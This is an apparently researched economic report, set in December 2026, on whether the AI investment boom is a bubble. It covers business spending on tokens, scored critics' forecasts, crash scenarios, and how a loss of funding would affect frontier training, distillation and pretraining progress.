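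The broader conclusion that most firms have seen little financial benefit has better support than the 95% figure. In October 2026 the chief economist at the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). Among McKinsey's respondents, 37% credited AI with some positive effect on operating profit. The two are compatible if many of the gains are small, or if respondents are too optimistic about their own projects.

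Employment has also barely changed. In a Census supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not affected their headcount over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had raised it, and 2.0% said it had lowered it. If companies were redesigning work on a large scale, we would expect more of them to report a change.

### Would people pay more?

Critics of the boom suspect that people use language models heavily because investors cover part of the cost. This is plausible for ChatGPT. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that over 100 million of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, so more than nine in ten paid nothing. If OpenAI had to cover the cost of serving them itself, it could show more advertising, answer with a cheaper model or limit free use. Many people might then use ChatGPT less, though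 existing models would remain available.

Business customers already pay for their tokens, and the price has been falling. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 in September. Providers cut prices and customers chose cheaper models, both of which lower this average. In October, Rike and Buchanan reported that Anthropic had released a new version of its small Haiku model alongside a 90% price cut to match OpenAI.

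Some companies had also made cheaper models the default for all staff. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September. Ramp's chief economist described this as a "crack in the AI thesis" rather than the bubble bursting (Fortune, 2026). The shift is bad for labs that need customers to buy their best models, but it supports the survival claim, because customers who wanted to save money switched models instead of giving up language models altogether. Few chose open-weight models, however. Ramp estimates that at most 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI do so.

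Real price rises have been rarer, so there is less evidence about them. In June 2025 Anysphere stopped giving Cursor's $20-a-month subscribers a fixed number of requests and instead gave them $20 worth of model use. Some users ran up unexpected charges, and the company apologised and offered refunds. That August, Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its subscriptions because a few customers were running its coding tool almost continuously. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Coding assistants kept growing after both changes, but the changes mainly affected the heaviest users, and the models were improving rapidly at the time.

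How people would respond to a general price rise probably depends on how much they spend now. The table uses Kharazian's October figures for spending per employee and shows what the same use would cost at three times the price.

| Ramp's business customers | AI spending per employee per year | At three times the price |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $196 | $588 |
| Top 10% | $9,600 | $28,800 |
| Top 1% | $122,400 | $367,200 |

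The median firm could easily absorb a tripling of its AI costs if AI saved each employee a few hours a year, but the heaviest spenders could not, because they would be paying as much for AI as for many of their engineers. The founder of a 700-person company told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that $5,000 a month per employee would be tolerable when engineers earn $200,000 to $400,000 a year, but firms in the top 1% already spend $10,000 a month.

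According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. A large price rise could therefore sharply reduce the number of tokens sold while most firms kept using AI modestly. That continued use would be enough for language models to survive, but the labs and their investors would be much worse off.

Prices may also not have to rise that much. Anthropic's revenue is already several times what it costs to serve its customers, and used chips can run smaller models for less than a dollar per million tokens. The larger subsidy goes to developing new models and serving free users. Businesses that need only an existing model could probably keep using it at close to today's price.

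### Did use fall when AI shares did?

The sell-off began in early October 2026, and lenders were soon as nervous as shareholders. Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that buyers of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds wanted returns of 15% to 16%.

Businesses did not cut back in October. Ramp's customers spent 1.65% more on AI than in September, a new record, and the share paying for it rose by one percentage point to 56.8%. The average price of tokens fell 21% over about the same month, so the number of tokens probably rose by more than a quarter:

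1.0165 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.29

This is approximate, because the spending total may include subscriptions as well as tokens. Even so, the number of tokens would have declined only if spending had fallen by more than a fifth.

The top 1% of firms cut their spending per employee by 9.7% in August, before the sell-off, and Ramp suggested that engineers' summer holidays might be partly responsible. Their monthly spending per employee then rose from $7,205 in August to about $10,200 in October. Ramp revises these figures as new transactions arrive, and the group is small, so neither change is strong evidence on its own.

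There is less evidence for November, when the worst falls took place. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of the month and more than 1.2 billion at the start of December, which rules out a large drop but doesn't show whether growth had slowed. Rents for some chip models were still rising in late November, which is consistent with strong demand for computing.

Official data are of little help because the Census Bureau changed its question just after the sell-off began. To comply with a presidential order, it began asking businesses on 19 October whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that the share answering "do not know" had risen to 13.9%, though nobody had established that the new wording was the cause. Any fall in the share answering yes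 could reflect confusion about the term.

A small fall in reported AI use can mislead even when the survey question stays the same. In September 2025 Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use by large companies appeared to fall from about 14% to 12%. By October 2026 about 41% of large companies were using AI. Part of that increase came from the broader survey question, but use measured by that question alone had risen by about ten percentage points since February.

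AI use therefore held up through the first weeks of the sell-off, much as internet use did after the Nasdaq's peak in 2000. But this was a mild test, because share prices fell for less than two months and investors were still funding AI companies. The firms in Ramp's top 1% are mostly technology, finance and technical companies backed by venture capital, and they can keep buying tokens through a short downturn with money they have already raised. If venture investors withdrew for a year or two, as they did after 2000, some of the largest buyers of tokens would run out of money, even if they still found the product useful.

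## Forecasts made against the hype and how they have fared

Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, critics of the AI boom were publishing forecasts of how it would end. Some predicted the money would run out, others that the technology would disappoint. By December 2026, enough time had passed to check many of these forecasts.

### Whether customers would cover the running costs

In December 2023 Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, divided technology bubbles into those that leave something useful behind and those that leave nothing. His example of the first was WorldCom, a fraud that left behind fibre people could still use, and his example of the second was Enron, the energy trading company, which he said left the world worse off in every way. Doctorow thought the outcome for AI depended on whether customers for large models would pay enough to keep the servers running.

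Doctorow was sceptical because the valuable uses seemed to tolerate few mistakes. A radiologist has to check an AI's reading of an X-ray because models make things up. If the radiologist studies each image as carefully as before and also consults the AI, the work becomes more accurate but more expensive, while AI companies were promising employers savings. Uses where mistakes hardly matter, such as drawing a character for a game, bring in little money. He couldn't think of any use that was both low-stakes and lucrative.

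Doctorow had overlooked work in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Programming is an example, and it turned out to come close to being both valuable and tolerant of errors. Software errors can be serious, but programmers can test code quickly, so a wrong answer often does little harm. *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, an article published in The Argument in spring 2026, puts the combined pay of American software engineers and testers at around $250 billion a year, so even a modest saving is worth a lot.

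Doctorow's doubt about running costs has so far proved wrong for Anthropic, whose customers paid nearly seven times the direct cost of serving them in the first half of 2026. But he also counted the cost of gathering data and training new models, and the evidence on that stricter test is mixed. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic had about $4.2 billion left after paying for the computing to train and run its models, before salaries and other expenses. According to an Epoch AI analysis cited in The Argument, OpenAI's GPT-5 made money from users, but not enough to repay the cost of training it before the next model replaced it.

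He also predicted that after a crash, small models would keep running on ordinary hardware, and many people would have learned to use AI programming tools and handle large amounts of data. He expected large models to disappear, leaving nobody able to derive better small ones. These predictions are untested because there has been no crash. The one about skills is the safest, while the one about large models looks doubtful because it relies on electricity costs, which are small compared with what customers already pay.

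Other critics also underestimated revenue. According to Understanding AI's March 2026 article *It still doesn't look like there's an AI bubble*, sceptics had doubted the labs' forecasts for the year. Anthropic had expected its revenue to rise from $4.7 billion in 2025 to more than $15 billion in 2026, and it earned about $33 billion in the first nine months. The journalist Derek Thompson had been "very certain" that AI was a bubble because spending seemed to be rising faster than revenue could. He changed his mind after Anthropic and OpenAI released much more capable agents in late 2025.

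### Zitron's conditions for a collapse

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter about the technology industry, is one of the most prominent people predicting a collapse. In August 2025 he answered "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, with his own forecast, *AI Bubble 2027*. It describes a series of events close to a full crash, in which big technology companies pull back, investment dries up, and AI companies fail because they can't raise money, go public or find a buyer.

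He declined to give a strict timeline but wrote about the 18 months ending in February 2027. He cited a venture capitalist who warned that venture funds would run out of money in six quarters if they kept investing at the same pace.

| Zitron's condition | Situation in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's growth slows | Revenue up 103% in a year | Failed so far |
| Funding for AI starts drying up | OpenAI announced $122 billion of new funding in March, and Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November | Failed so far |
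| OpenAI or Anthropic collapses | Both are still in business | Failed so far |
| Going public is nearly impossible for either lab | Anthropic held the largest public offering on record | Failed |
| A big technology company ends its AI spending spree, partly because it has built enough | No sign of this | Failed so far |
| Markets press big technology companies to justify their AI spending | Their shares fell in November, partly because of doubts about spending | Partly met |
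| AI start-ups begin to die | Zitron gave no number or rate | Too vague to score |
| CoreWeave dies | It is growing quickly and losing more money | Failed so far |
| The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, fails, or OpenAI can't pay for it | Payments may not reach their full level until 2028 | Open |

Zitron presented most of these as events that would have to happen before the boom could end, so counting each one as a separate failed prediction would be unfair. But he also wrote that several would happen, including the collapse of CoreWeave.

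Zitron had expected the AI story to crumble once Nvidia's growth slowed, but the company lost nearly half its market value while its sales were accelerating. Its revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 20% from the previous quarter. The fall in market value better fits another of his claims, that the boom runs on "vibes" and would end in an emotional reaction.

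Nvidia's growth may soon slow without proving much. The company expects its revenue to grow about 75% in its 2028 financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That is slower than 103%, but it would still add more than $300 billion to annual sales, so Zitron's condition needed a number to be useful.

Zitron's diagnosis of CoreWeave was better than his prediction. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reported that third-quarter revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, while the net loss grew from $110 million to $709 million. Operating income was $207 million, about a quarter of the company's $846 million in interest costs. CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt and expected customers to pay about $9 billion in advance over the next three months. It was planning a loan tied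 to customer contracts, at about half the interest rate on its junk bonds, so lenders seem to trust CoreWeave's customers much more than CoreWeave. If those customers cut back, Zitron could still be right about the company, perhaps later than he expected.

He wrongly predicted that going public would be nearly impossible, but he also said that a successful listing would expose "rotten economics". Anthropic's filing did reveal enormous commitments to cloud companies, but it also showed revenue far above the cost of serving customers, which his argument gave readers no reason to expect.

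The Argument points out a tension in Zitron's case. He argues that companies are building far more data centres than customers will need, but also that many of the promised ones are not getting built. Both may be partly true, but every cancelled project makes a glut less likely.

Zitron has been predicting a collapse since at least March 2024, when he asked whether AI had peaked. He continued to make this argument in 2026, from *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* in January to *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* on 1 December. In *Bursting Bubbles* (2026), he complains that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong".

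His complaint is partly fair. If AI investment never earns back its cost, someone who said so in 2024 was right about overinvestment, however long prices took to fall. But the date matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to sell shares or sign a long lease, and a forecaster who postpones the predicted date every year can never be proved wrong. One missed deadline is also weak evidence against a forecaster, since only about half of the American booms that Greenwood and colleagues studied ended in a crash.

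### Predictions about what the models could do

Zitron has also made claims about the technology itself. In *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of commentary, the blogger Nick Heer says that Zitron writes mainly about AI's economic case and its usefulness, and argues strongly against both. In summer 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked" and wasn't getting much more efficient. This claim has clearly failed. According to The Argument, models improved faster over the next two years than over the previous two, and the cost of getting answers as good as GPT-4's fell to about a thousandth.

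Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, publishes predictions every year and scores them afterwards. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he sorted his predictions by confidence. At the end of that year, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. The table covers those of his dated predictions that bear on the boom or are easiest to check.

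| Marcus's prediction | For | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as people | 2025 | Met |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | 2025 | Met |
| Valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall | 2025 | Failed for the leaders |
| AI becomes an issue in the American midterm elections | 2026 | Met |
| People will remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble" | Later judgement | Failing |
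| No AGI | 2026 and 2027 | Open, and dependent on the definition |

Sixteen out of 17 is less impressive than it sounds, because more than half of the high-confidence predictions were that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, high power consumption or errors in reasoning. If each of 17 predictions had a 90% chance of coming true, a forecaster would get about 15 right on average. The prediction that "Hallucinations will continue to haunt generative AI" also has no threshold, so almost any number of errors would satisfy it.

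Some of the safe predictions were still useful because famous people were predicting the opposite. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Marcus said it wouldn't be, and he was right. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, a broader analysis by davegoldblatt, covers 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's posts between 2022 and 2026.

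Marcus has been much less successful at predicting investors' behaviour. He had doubted whether OpenAI could raise much more money, especially at a valuation above $150 billion, and wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". His "peak bubble" prediction has also fared poorly, since Nvidia's shares reached their highest price in October 2026 and Anthropic's record listing came a month later. Marcus did allow that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

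His record for 2025 is also weak evidence about 2026, when he argued that progress from making models larger had reached diminishing returns. For comparison, the forecasts for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence were somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, by the blog's own scoring. The same author also underestimated capability in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reports that by early March, a January forecast of the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked too low. After AI systems proved dozens of theorems, the author also decided that it had been wrong to predict that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though the case was more ambiguous than it first appeared.

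### Benefits that arrive after the debts

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks AI works but that a crash is still a serious possibility. In a passage quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Guys Didn’t Need to Sell AI So Hard*, he predicts an expensive build-out, then a "huge bust" when people realise they don't know how to use AI productively, and then a slow revival as they work it out.

In October 2025, Smith (2025) wrote in *America's future could hinge on whether AI slightly disappoints* that the AI sector "could very well crash in the next year or two". That sets a deadline of October 2027, but "could very well" doesn't specify a probability. He argued that AI could cause a crash just by slightly disappointing its most ardent optimists.

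That December, Smith (2025), in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*, described three ways this might happen:

- **Virtual reality:** the technology isn't useful enough. Meta spent $77 billion developing a virtual world that few people wanted.
- **Railways:** the technology is very useful, but the benefits arrive after the loans are due.
- **Airlines:** the technology is useful straight away, but competition leaves the companies that provide it with little profit.

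Smith rejects the virtual reality scenario because people who try AI tend to keep using it, and later evidence supports him. He considers the railway scenario "at least fairly likely". DeLong (2025), an economist who reposted part of the article, thinks the airline scenario is "highly likely to be correct". Anthropic's margins in 2026 are not yet as thin as an airline's, though its spending on new models may have the same effect on profit.

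Many American railway loans went bad in 1873, but total track length kept growing, with only a brief slowdown. The Sears catalogue, which used the railways to sell goods across the country, did not appear until 1888. Smith concludes that Americans financed railways faster than the companies could earn money from them, but did not build too many.

A good investment can bankrupt its owner. Suppose a railway costs $10 billion, earns nothing for five years, and then earns $2.5 billion a year for ten years. Discounted at 8% a year, that income is worth about $11.4 billion at the start, so an owner who can wait for the income should build it. But an owner who borrowed the whole cost for five years at the same rate would owe about $14.7 billion before the railway earned anything.

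A data centre would fare worse, because chips that last five years would reach the end of their lives just as the income began.

Smith also proposes judging the danger by comparing a company's spending on data centres with its earnings. A company that earns $50 billion a year and spends $40 billion on data centres can survive losing the whole investment. If it spends $70 billion a year, it might need a couple of years of losses to repay its loans. By this measure the risk rose during 2026, as the hyperscalers' investment caught up with the cash from their operations.

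The build-out has happened, but it is not yet clear whether the crash and revival will follow. Smith may be wrong about when people learn to use AI, because programmers learned before any crash. But most firms still report little financial benefit, which fits his expectation of a slow start.

### Why adoption might take decades

Smith's railway scenario depends on the benefits arriving slowly. The best-known argument that they will is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in contrast to the view that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant.

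They distinguish three processes that move at different speeds. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into applications, and people and organisations adopt the applications. A lab might release a better model within months. A company then has to turn it into a medical product and show that it is safe, and hospitals have to train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

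Suppose research takes one year, building applications takes three and adoption takes fifteen. If researchers work ten times faster, the total falls only from 19 years to 18.1. If companies also build applications ten times faster, it falls to 15.4. Only faster adoption makes a large difference, so rapid progress in the laboratory may be a poor guide to when the economy will change.

It is too early to judge the forecast that large effects will take decades. Surveys support it so far, because few firms have changed their headcount and most workers use AI for only a small part of the week. ChatGPT spread quickly, with more than a billion people using it within four years, but people can ask a chatbot for advice without institutions such as hospitals changing how they work.

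That distinction is reasonable, but supporters could make the theory impossible to refute by classing every fast change as mere use and every slow one as true adoption. A fair test would be whether a field such as medicine hands important decisions to AI within a few years. Kapoor has since helped to make a forecast with a date. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint article with people behind "AI 2027", reports that both sides expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. They also expect it to have an economic impact comparable to the internet's.

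*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that it plays down the changes superintelligent AI may bring. The first point isn't evidence against the essay, since people can also wish for things that are true. The second is more serious if AI can speed up adoption. An AI that could redesign a company's procedures, retrain its staff and check the results would shorten the fifteen-year step too. Some discoveries also need very little adoption. For example, mathematicians can use a new theorem as soon as someone has checked the proof.

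In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They also reject the view that existing institutions are fixed. For example, they want researchers to ask whether clinical trials could safely become faster if trials delay new drugs.

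They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If the gap closes, one of the main reasons to expect slow adoption will weaken, though hospitals will still need time to change.

This argument supports the gradual integration claim, but it is bad news for investors who need quick returns. If AI takes twenty years to change most industries, repayment of companies' loans due within five or ten years depends heavily on the few industries that adopt it first.

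### If people buy tools that do not work well

Most of these forecasters assume that a tool's survival depends on how useful it is. "Slopworld 2035", a 2025 story by the blogger titotal, imagines that AI remains mediocre but that hype and overconfidence persuade organisations to rely on it anyway. The author says the story isn't a forecast, so it can't be scored, but it shows how language models could survive without being very useful.

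This could happen when the person who buys a tool doesn't have to deal with its mistakes. Smith quotes Bloomberg on research into "workslop", AI-generated material that looks like good work but does little to advance a task. An employee might save an hour by generating a report that takes a colleague two hours to correct, yet the tool would look successful to a manager who counts reports.

Zitron makes a similar argument about executives. He thinks language models impress leaders who are far removed from the work, and that companies will be slow to abandon "AI-first" policies until one does and the rest follow. If he is right, use could hold up early in a crash and then fall suddenly.

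There is some evidence against this as a general account. At the company that ordered its developers to double their output, the share of changes later reversed did not rise. Many businesses also moved to cheaper models in 2026, so at least some people were paying attention to costs. But the account is still a good reason not to treat continued use as proof that a tool is useful, particularly where nobody measures the quality of the work.

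### The direction of the errors

"Hype" and "anti-hype" each cover several opinions, though people often treat each as one. *VET* (Morris, 2026) classifies claims about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, which are roughly whether AI is good or bad, how well it works, and where it is heading. None of these determines who will make money, so financial forecasts need to be scored separately.

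| Forecaster | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorow, 2023 | Revenue compared with running costs | Too pessimistic so far |
| Thompson, before late 2025 | Revenue compared with spending | Too pessimistic, by his own later judgement |
| Planned Obsolescence, for 2025 | Revenue | Much too pessimistic |
| Marcus, before 2025 | OpenAI's ability to raise money | Too pessimistic |
| Zitron, 2025 | The labs' ability to go public | Too pessimistic |
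| Zitron, 2024 | Capability | Much too pessimistic |
| Marcus, for 2025 | Capability | Few clear errors |
| Planned Obsolescence, for 2025 | Test scores | Somewhat too optimistic |
| Planned Obsolescence, for 2026 | Capability | Too pessimistic |

The errors about revenue and funding are all in the same direction. Capability errors are more mixed for 2025, when modest forecasts did well, and lean towards pessimism in 2026. This is a small sample of well-known forecasters, and Planned Obsolescence wasn't written mainly to counter hype, so the pattern can't show how sceptics in general have done.

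Part of the pattern comes from one mistake leading to another. In 2024 it was reasonable to argue that AI companies would run out of money unless their products improved a great deal. The products did improve, so critics who had expected little progress were also wrong about sales. But a critic can be right about capability and still be wrong about finance, as Marcus's record for 2025 shows.

Incentives may also affect these forecasts. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that criticism should be as forceful as the hype but never more so, and that pessimism has become lucrative. Zitron sells a newsletter about the finances of the AI bubble for $70 a year, though the labs have far more money at stake in optimism. An incentive doesn't make a forecast wrong, but writers who answer exaggerated claims can be tempted to exaggerate too. To rebut the claim that AI will transform everything by 2027, a critic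 only needs to show that adoption will be slower. Zitron went much further and predicted that leading companies would fail.

The assessment of the financial forecasts could also change quickly, because any prediction of a crash looks wrong while the boom continues. If funding ran out and CoreWeave failed in spring 2027, Zitron's forecast would have been only a few months late, but his 2024 claim that generative AI had peaked would still be wrong.

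## What a loss of funding would do to further AI progress

Even if existing language models kept running after a crash, developers might stop producing better ones. How far progress slowed would depend on who lost money.

### Three depths of crash

| What happens | Who could still pay for frontier training | Who probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| Only share prices fall | Hyperscalers, Anthropic and OpenAI | Start-ups that must sell shares soon |
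| Borrowing also dries up and neoclouds fail | Hyperscalers with large profits, and the biggest labs on a smaller scale | Labs with little revenue |
| Hyperscalers also cut spending | The few companies that still make AI a priority, and perhaps governments | Most other developers |

If share prices alone fell, the leading labs could continue for some time. Anthropic held $131 billion before its public offering raised about $81 billion more. At the rate it spent on computing for future models in the first half of 2026, that money would last almost eleven years. But if this spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would run out in the first half of 2028, assuming revenue contributed nothing.

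If the hyperscalers could not borrow either, they would have to pay for construction from their own cash. Five big technology companies were spending 60% of their operating cash on capital expenditure in June 2025, according to *When it all comes crashing down* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. On Epoch AI's trend, that share would reach 100% around the third quarter of 2026. After that, capital expenditure could grow only as fast as operating cash, at about 23% a year instead of 70%. Even if the companies paid their shareholders nothing, it would be 28% below trend after one year and 48% below after two.

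Fewer companies would probably train frontier models. According to the Bulletin, Kshirsagar thinks heavily discounted three-year-old chips would not help newcomers challenge the big companies, which can afford the latest hardware. Chinese developers might gain ground. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that China is less exposed to a crash because its policy centres on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services.

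If the hyperscalers cut spending too, the supply of computing would not collapse at once. Suppose a company's yearly spending on chips has grown 70% a year, from $1 billion to $8.4 billion in the fifth year, and that chips last five years. It now owns chips that cost $18.9 billion. If it halves its spending to $4.2 billion a year, it still buys more than it retires for three years, and the total cost of the chips it owns peaks at about $25.8 billion. On the old trend, that total would have reached $93 billion by then. The company would eventually own less than it does now only if it cut spending by more than about 55%.

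After a crash, a lab could probably still afford to train another model of today's size, since even the most expensive training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The research needed to build a much better model would be harder to afford. Only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, so a lab that had to save money would probably cut experiments first.

### Whether a bubble would mean that human-level AI is far off

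*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around the end of 2025, argues that a bubble would mean language models are not a quick path to AGI (human-level AI), because if they were, "then we'd certainly not be in a bubble".

The premise is too strong by the post's own reasoning. The post says AI could be "completely transformational" and still be a bubble, because open-weight models are at most about a year behind the best ones. If the leading companies became very profitable, others could buy some chips and sell a similar service cheaply.

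Competition could drive down the price of human-level AI too. Suppose an AI can do a job worth $50,000 a year and needs $2,000 of computing to do it. A company with no rivals could charge almost $50,000. If two companies had equally good AIs, each could win customers by undercutting the other, and the price might fall close to $2,000. Employers would get most of the benefit, and the developers would have little left to repay the cost of building the AI.

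The premise would be safer if one lab got so far ahead that nobody could catch up for years. Its investors might make a fortune, but those who had backed its rivals could still lose everything.

A crash should still lower confidence in a quick path to AGI somewhat. Suppose someone puts the chance of such a path at 30%, and thinks a crash has a 25% chance of happening if the path exists and a 60% chance if it doesn't. After a crash, their estimate should be:

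(0.30 × 0.25) ÷ (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

These numbers are invented, but they show how a crash could halve someone's estimate without settling the question. If the crash plainly had another cause, such as rising interest rates, the estimate should change less.

### Funding and credibility for AI safety research

The LessWrong post is mainly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It predicts that a crash would badly damage the field. Many funders would leave, journals and journalists would lose interest, and talented young people would be put off. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose credibility because they had promoted the idea that language models lead to AGI, and the public might dismiss warnings about AGI as sales talk.

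*how i hope the ea community will respond to the ai bubble* makes a similar point about effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety. It argues that a crash would be strong evidence that the movement's optimism about AI capabilities was misplaced. It also expresses hope that the movement would examine itself as it did after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors.

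The expectation about funding is plausible, because after the AI boom of the 1980s, people stopped paying for useful research along with the failures. A lab short of cash might also cut safety research before it cut products that bring in revenue. But the post also argues that if language models aren't close to AGI, researchers have more time to prepare. It recommends citing the ways current AI misbehaves as examples of the alignment problem, and working more closely with people who study AI's present harms.

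The loss of credibility seems less certain than it did when the post appeared, because part of the case for caution now rests on published measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released data on how fast the company's models were improving and proposed using such measurements to set shared safety standards. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied with that company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and wrote that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. A fall in share prices would not make those measurements wrong, though many people might stop paying attention.

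### Buying the wreckage

One reader of the LessWrong post replied that a crash would not stop progress, because a survivor such as Google could choose from the failed companies' researchers and almost-finished data centres. The reader estimated that one company with yearly revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion could support 2 to 4 gigawatts of computing for training by 2030, and the same amount for inference.

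The arithmetic holds up. Equipment that lasts five years has to earn about a quarter of its price each year to give investors 8%. With Epoch AI's costs, a gigawatt therefore needs:

$38 billion ÷ 4 + $0.9 billion ≈ $10.4 billion a year

Four to eight gigawatts in total would cost about $42 billion to $83 billion a year, very close to the reader's range.

Anthropic's revenue had already reached that range by the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of about $67 billion, but it can't spend all of this on computing. It spent about 74% of its revenue on computing in the first half of the year, according to Kahn's figures. The same share of $67 billion is about $50 billion, enough for 4.8 gigawatts, or 2.4 gigawatts each for training and inference.

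A crash would probably reduce revenue, since some of the largest buyers of tokens depend on venture capital. If Anthropic's revenue halved, the same share of it would cover only about 2.4 gigawatts in total. But if Anthropic could buy failed data centres for 40% of what they cost to build, a gigawatt would cost only about $4.7 billion a year, and the same money would cover more than 5 gigawatts. The saving would last until the chips needed replacing. Anthropic might also struggle to take advantage of such prices, because it has already committed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases.

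The reader thought a bubble might leave the models of 2031 with as little as a third of the training computing they would otherwise have had. In an earlier comment, the same reader estimated that training computing would grow 2,000-fold to 10,000-fold from 2022 to 2030, or roughly threefold a year. At that pace, losing two-thirds of the computing would set training back by about a year. Recovery could take much longer if, as the reader expects, growth after about 2030 depends mostly on chips becoming better value.

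### Small models without new large ones

Small models often get much of their ability from large ones through a method called distillation. A developer gives a large model, the teacher, thousands or millions of questions and collects its answers. The developer then trains a small model, the student, to predict those answers token by token. This training doesn't use the teacher's internal workings, but it provides far more worked examples than developers could afford to have people write.

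A developer who has the teacher's files can also copy its uncertainty. Asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 8%. Training then adjusts the student to reduce:

error = −Σ q(token) × log p(token)

q is the probability the teacher gives each possible token, p is the probability the student gives it, and Σ adds over all possible tokens. The error is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match, so the student learns that Sydney is a plausible wrong answer, which it would not learn from the word "Canberra" alone.

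In its January 2025 report on R1, a large reasoning model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested how much a smaller model gains from training on a larger model's output. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on examples produced with R1's help solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size trained on problems by trial and error.

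If no new large models appeared, small models would have no better teachers to learn from, and we would expect their progress to slow, though probably not to stop immediately. Developers could keep using the best existing open-weight models as teachers, choose better examples and train small models for narrower jobs. Small models can also improve through practice, without a teacher, where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Progress would be more limited in areas such as legal advice or writing, where no program can check the work. Doctorow expects that nobody could derive better small models after a crash, but that would require the large ones to disappear altogether, which anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can prevent.

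### Does progress still depend on money?

The evidence that better research can replace spending has grown during 2026. Part of it concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict ordinary text, before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −average of log(probability given to the token that actually came next)

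A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI supplied to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

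The LessWrong post assumed that scaling laws, the observed pattern that more computing lowers the loss, had ended. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as evidence against such claims. The post was partly right, however, since OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve in OpenAI's data is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the test sample is small.

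Even if the acceleration is real, it may have required a great deal of money. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power it had built up in the meantime. A lab without funding could not do the same. But Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks more efficient use of computing explains a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research. Researchers would need to know how much computing each model used to separate the two explanations.

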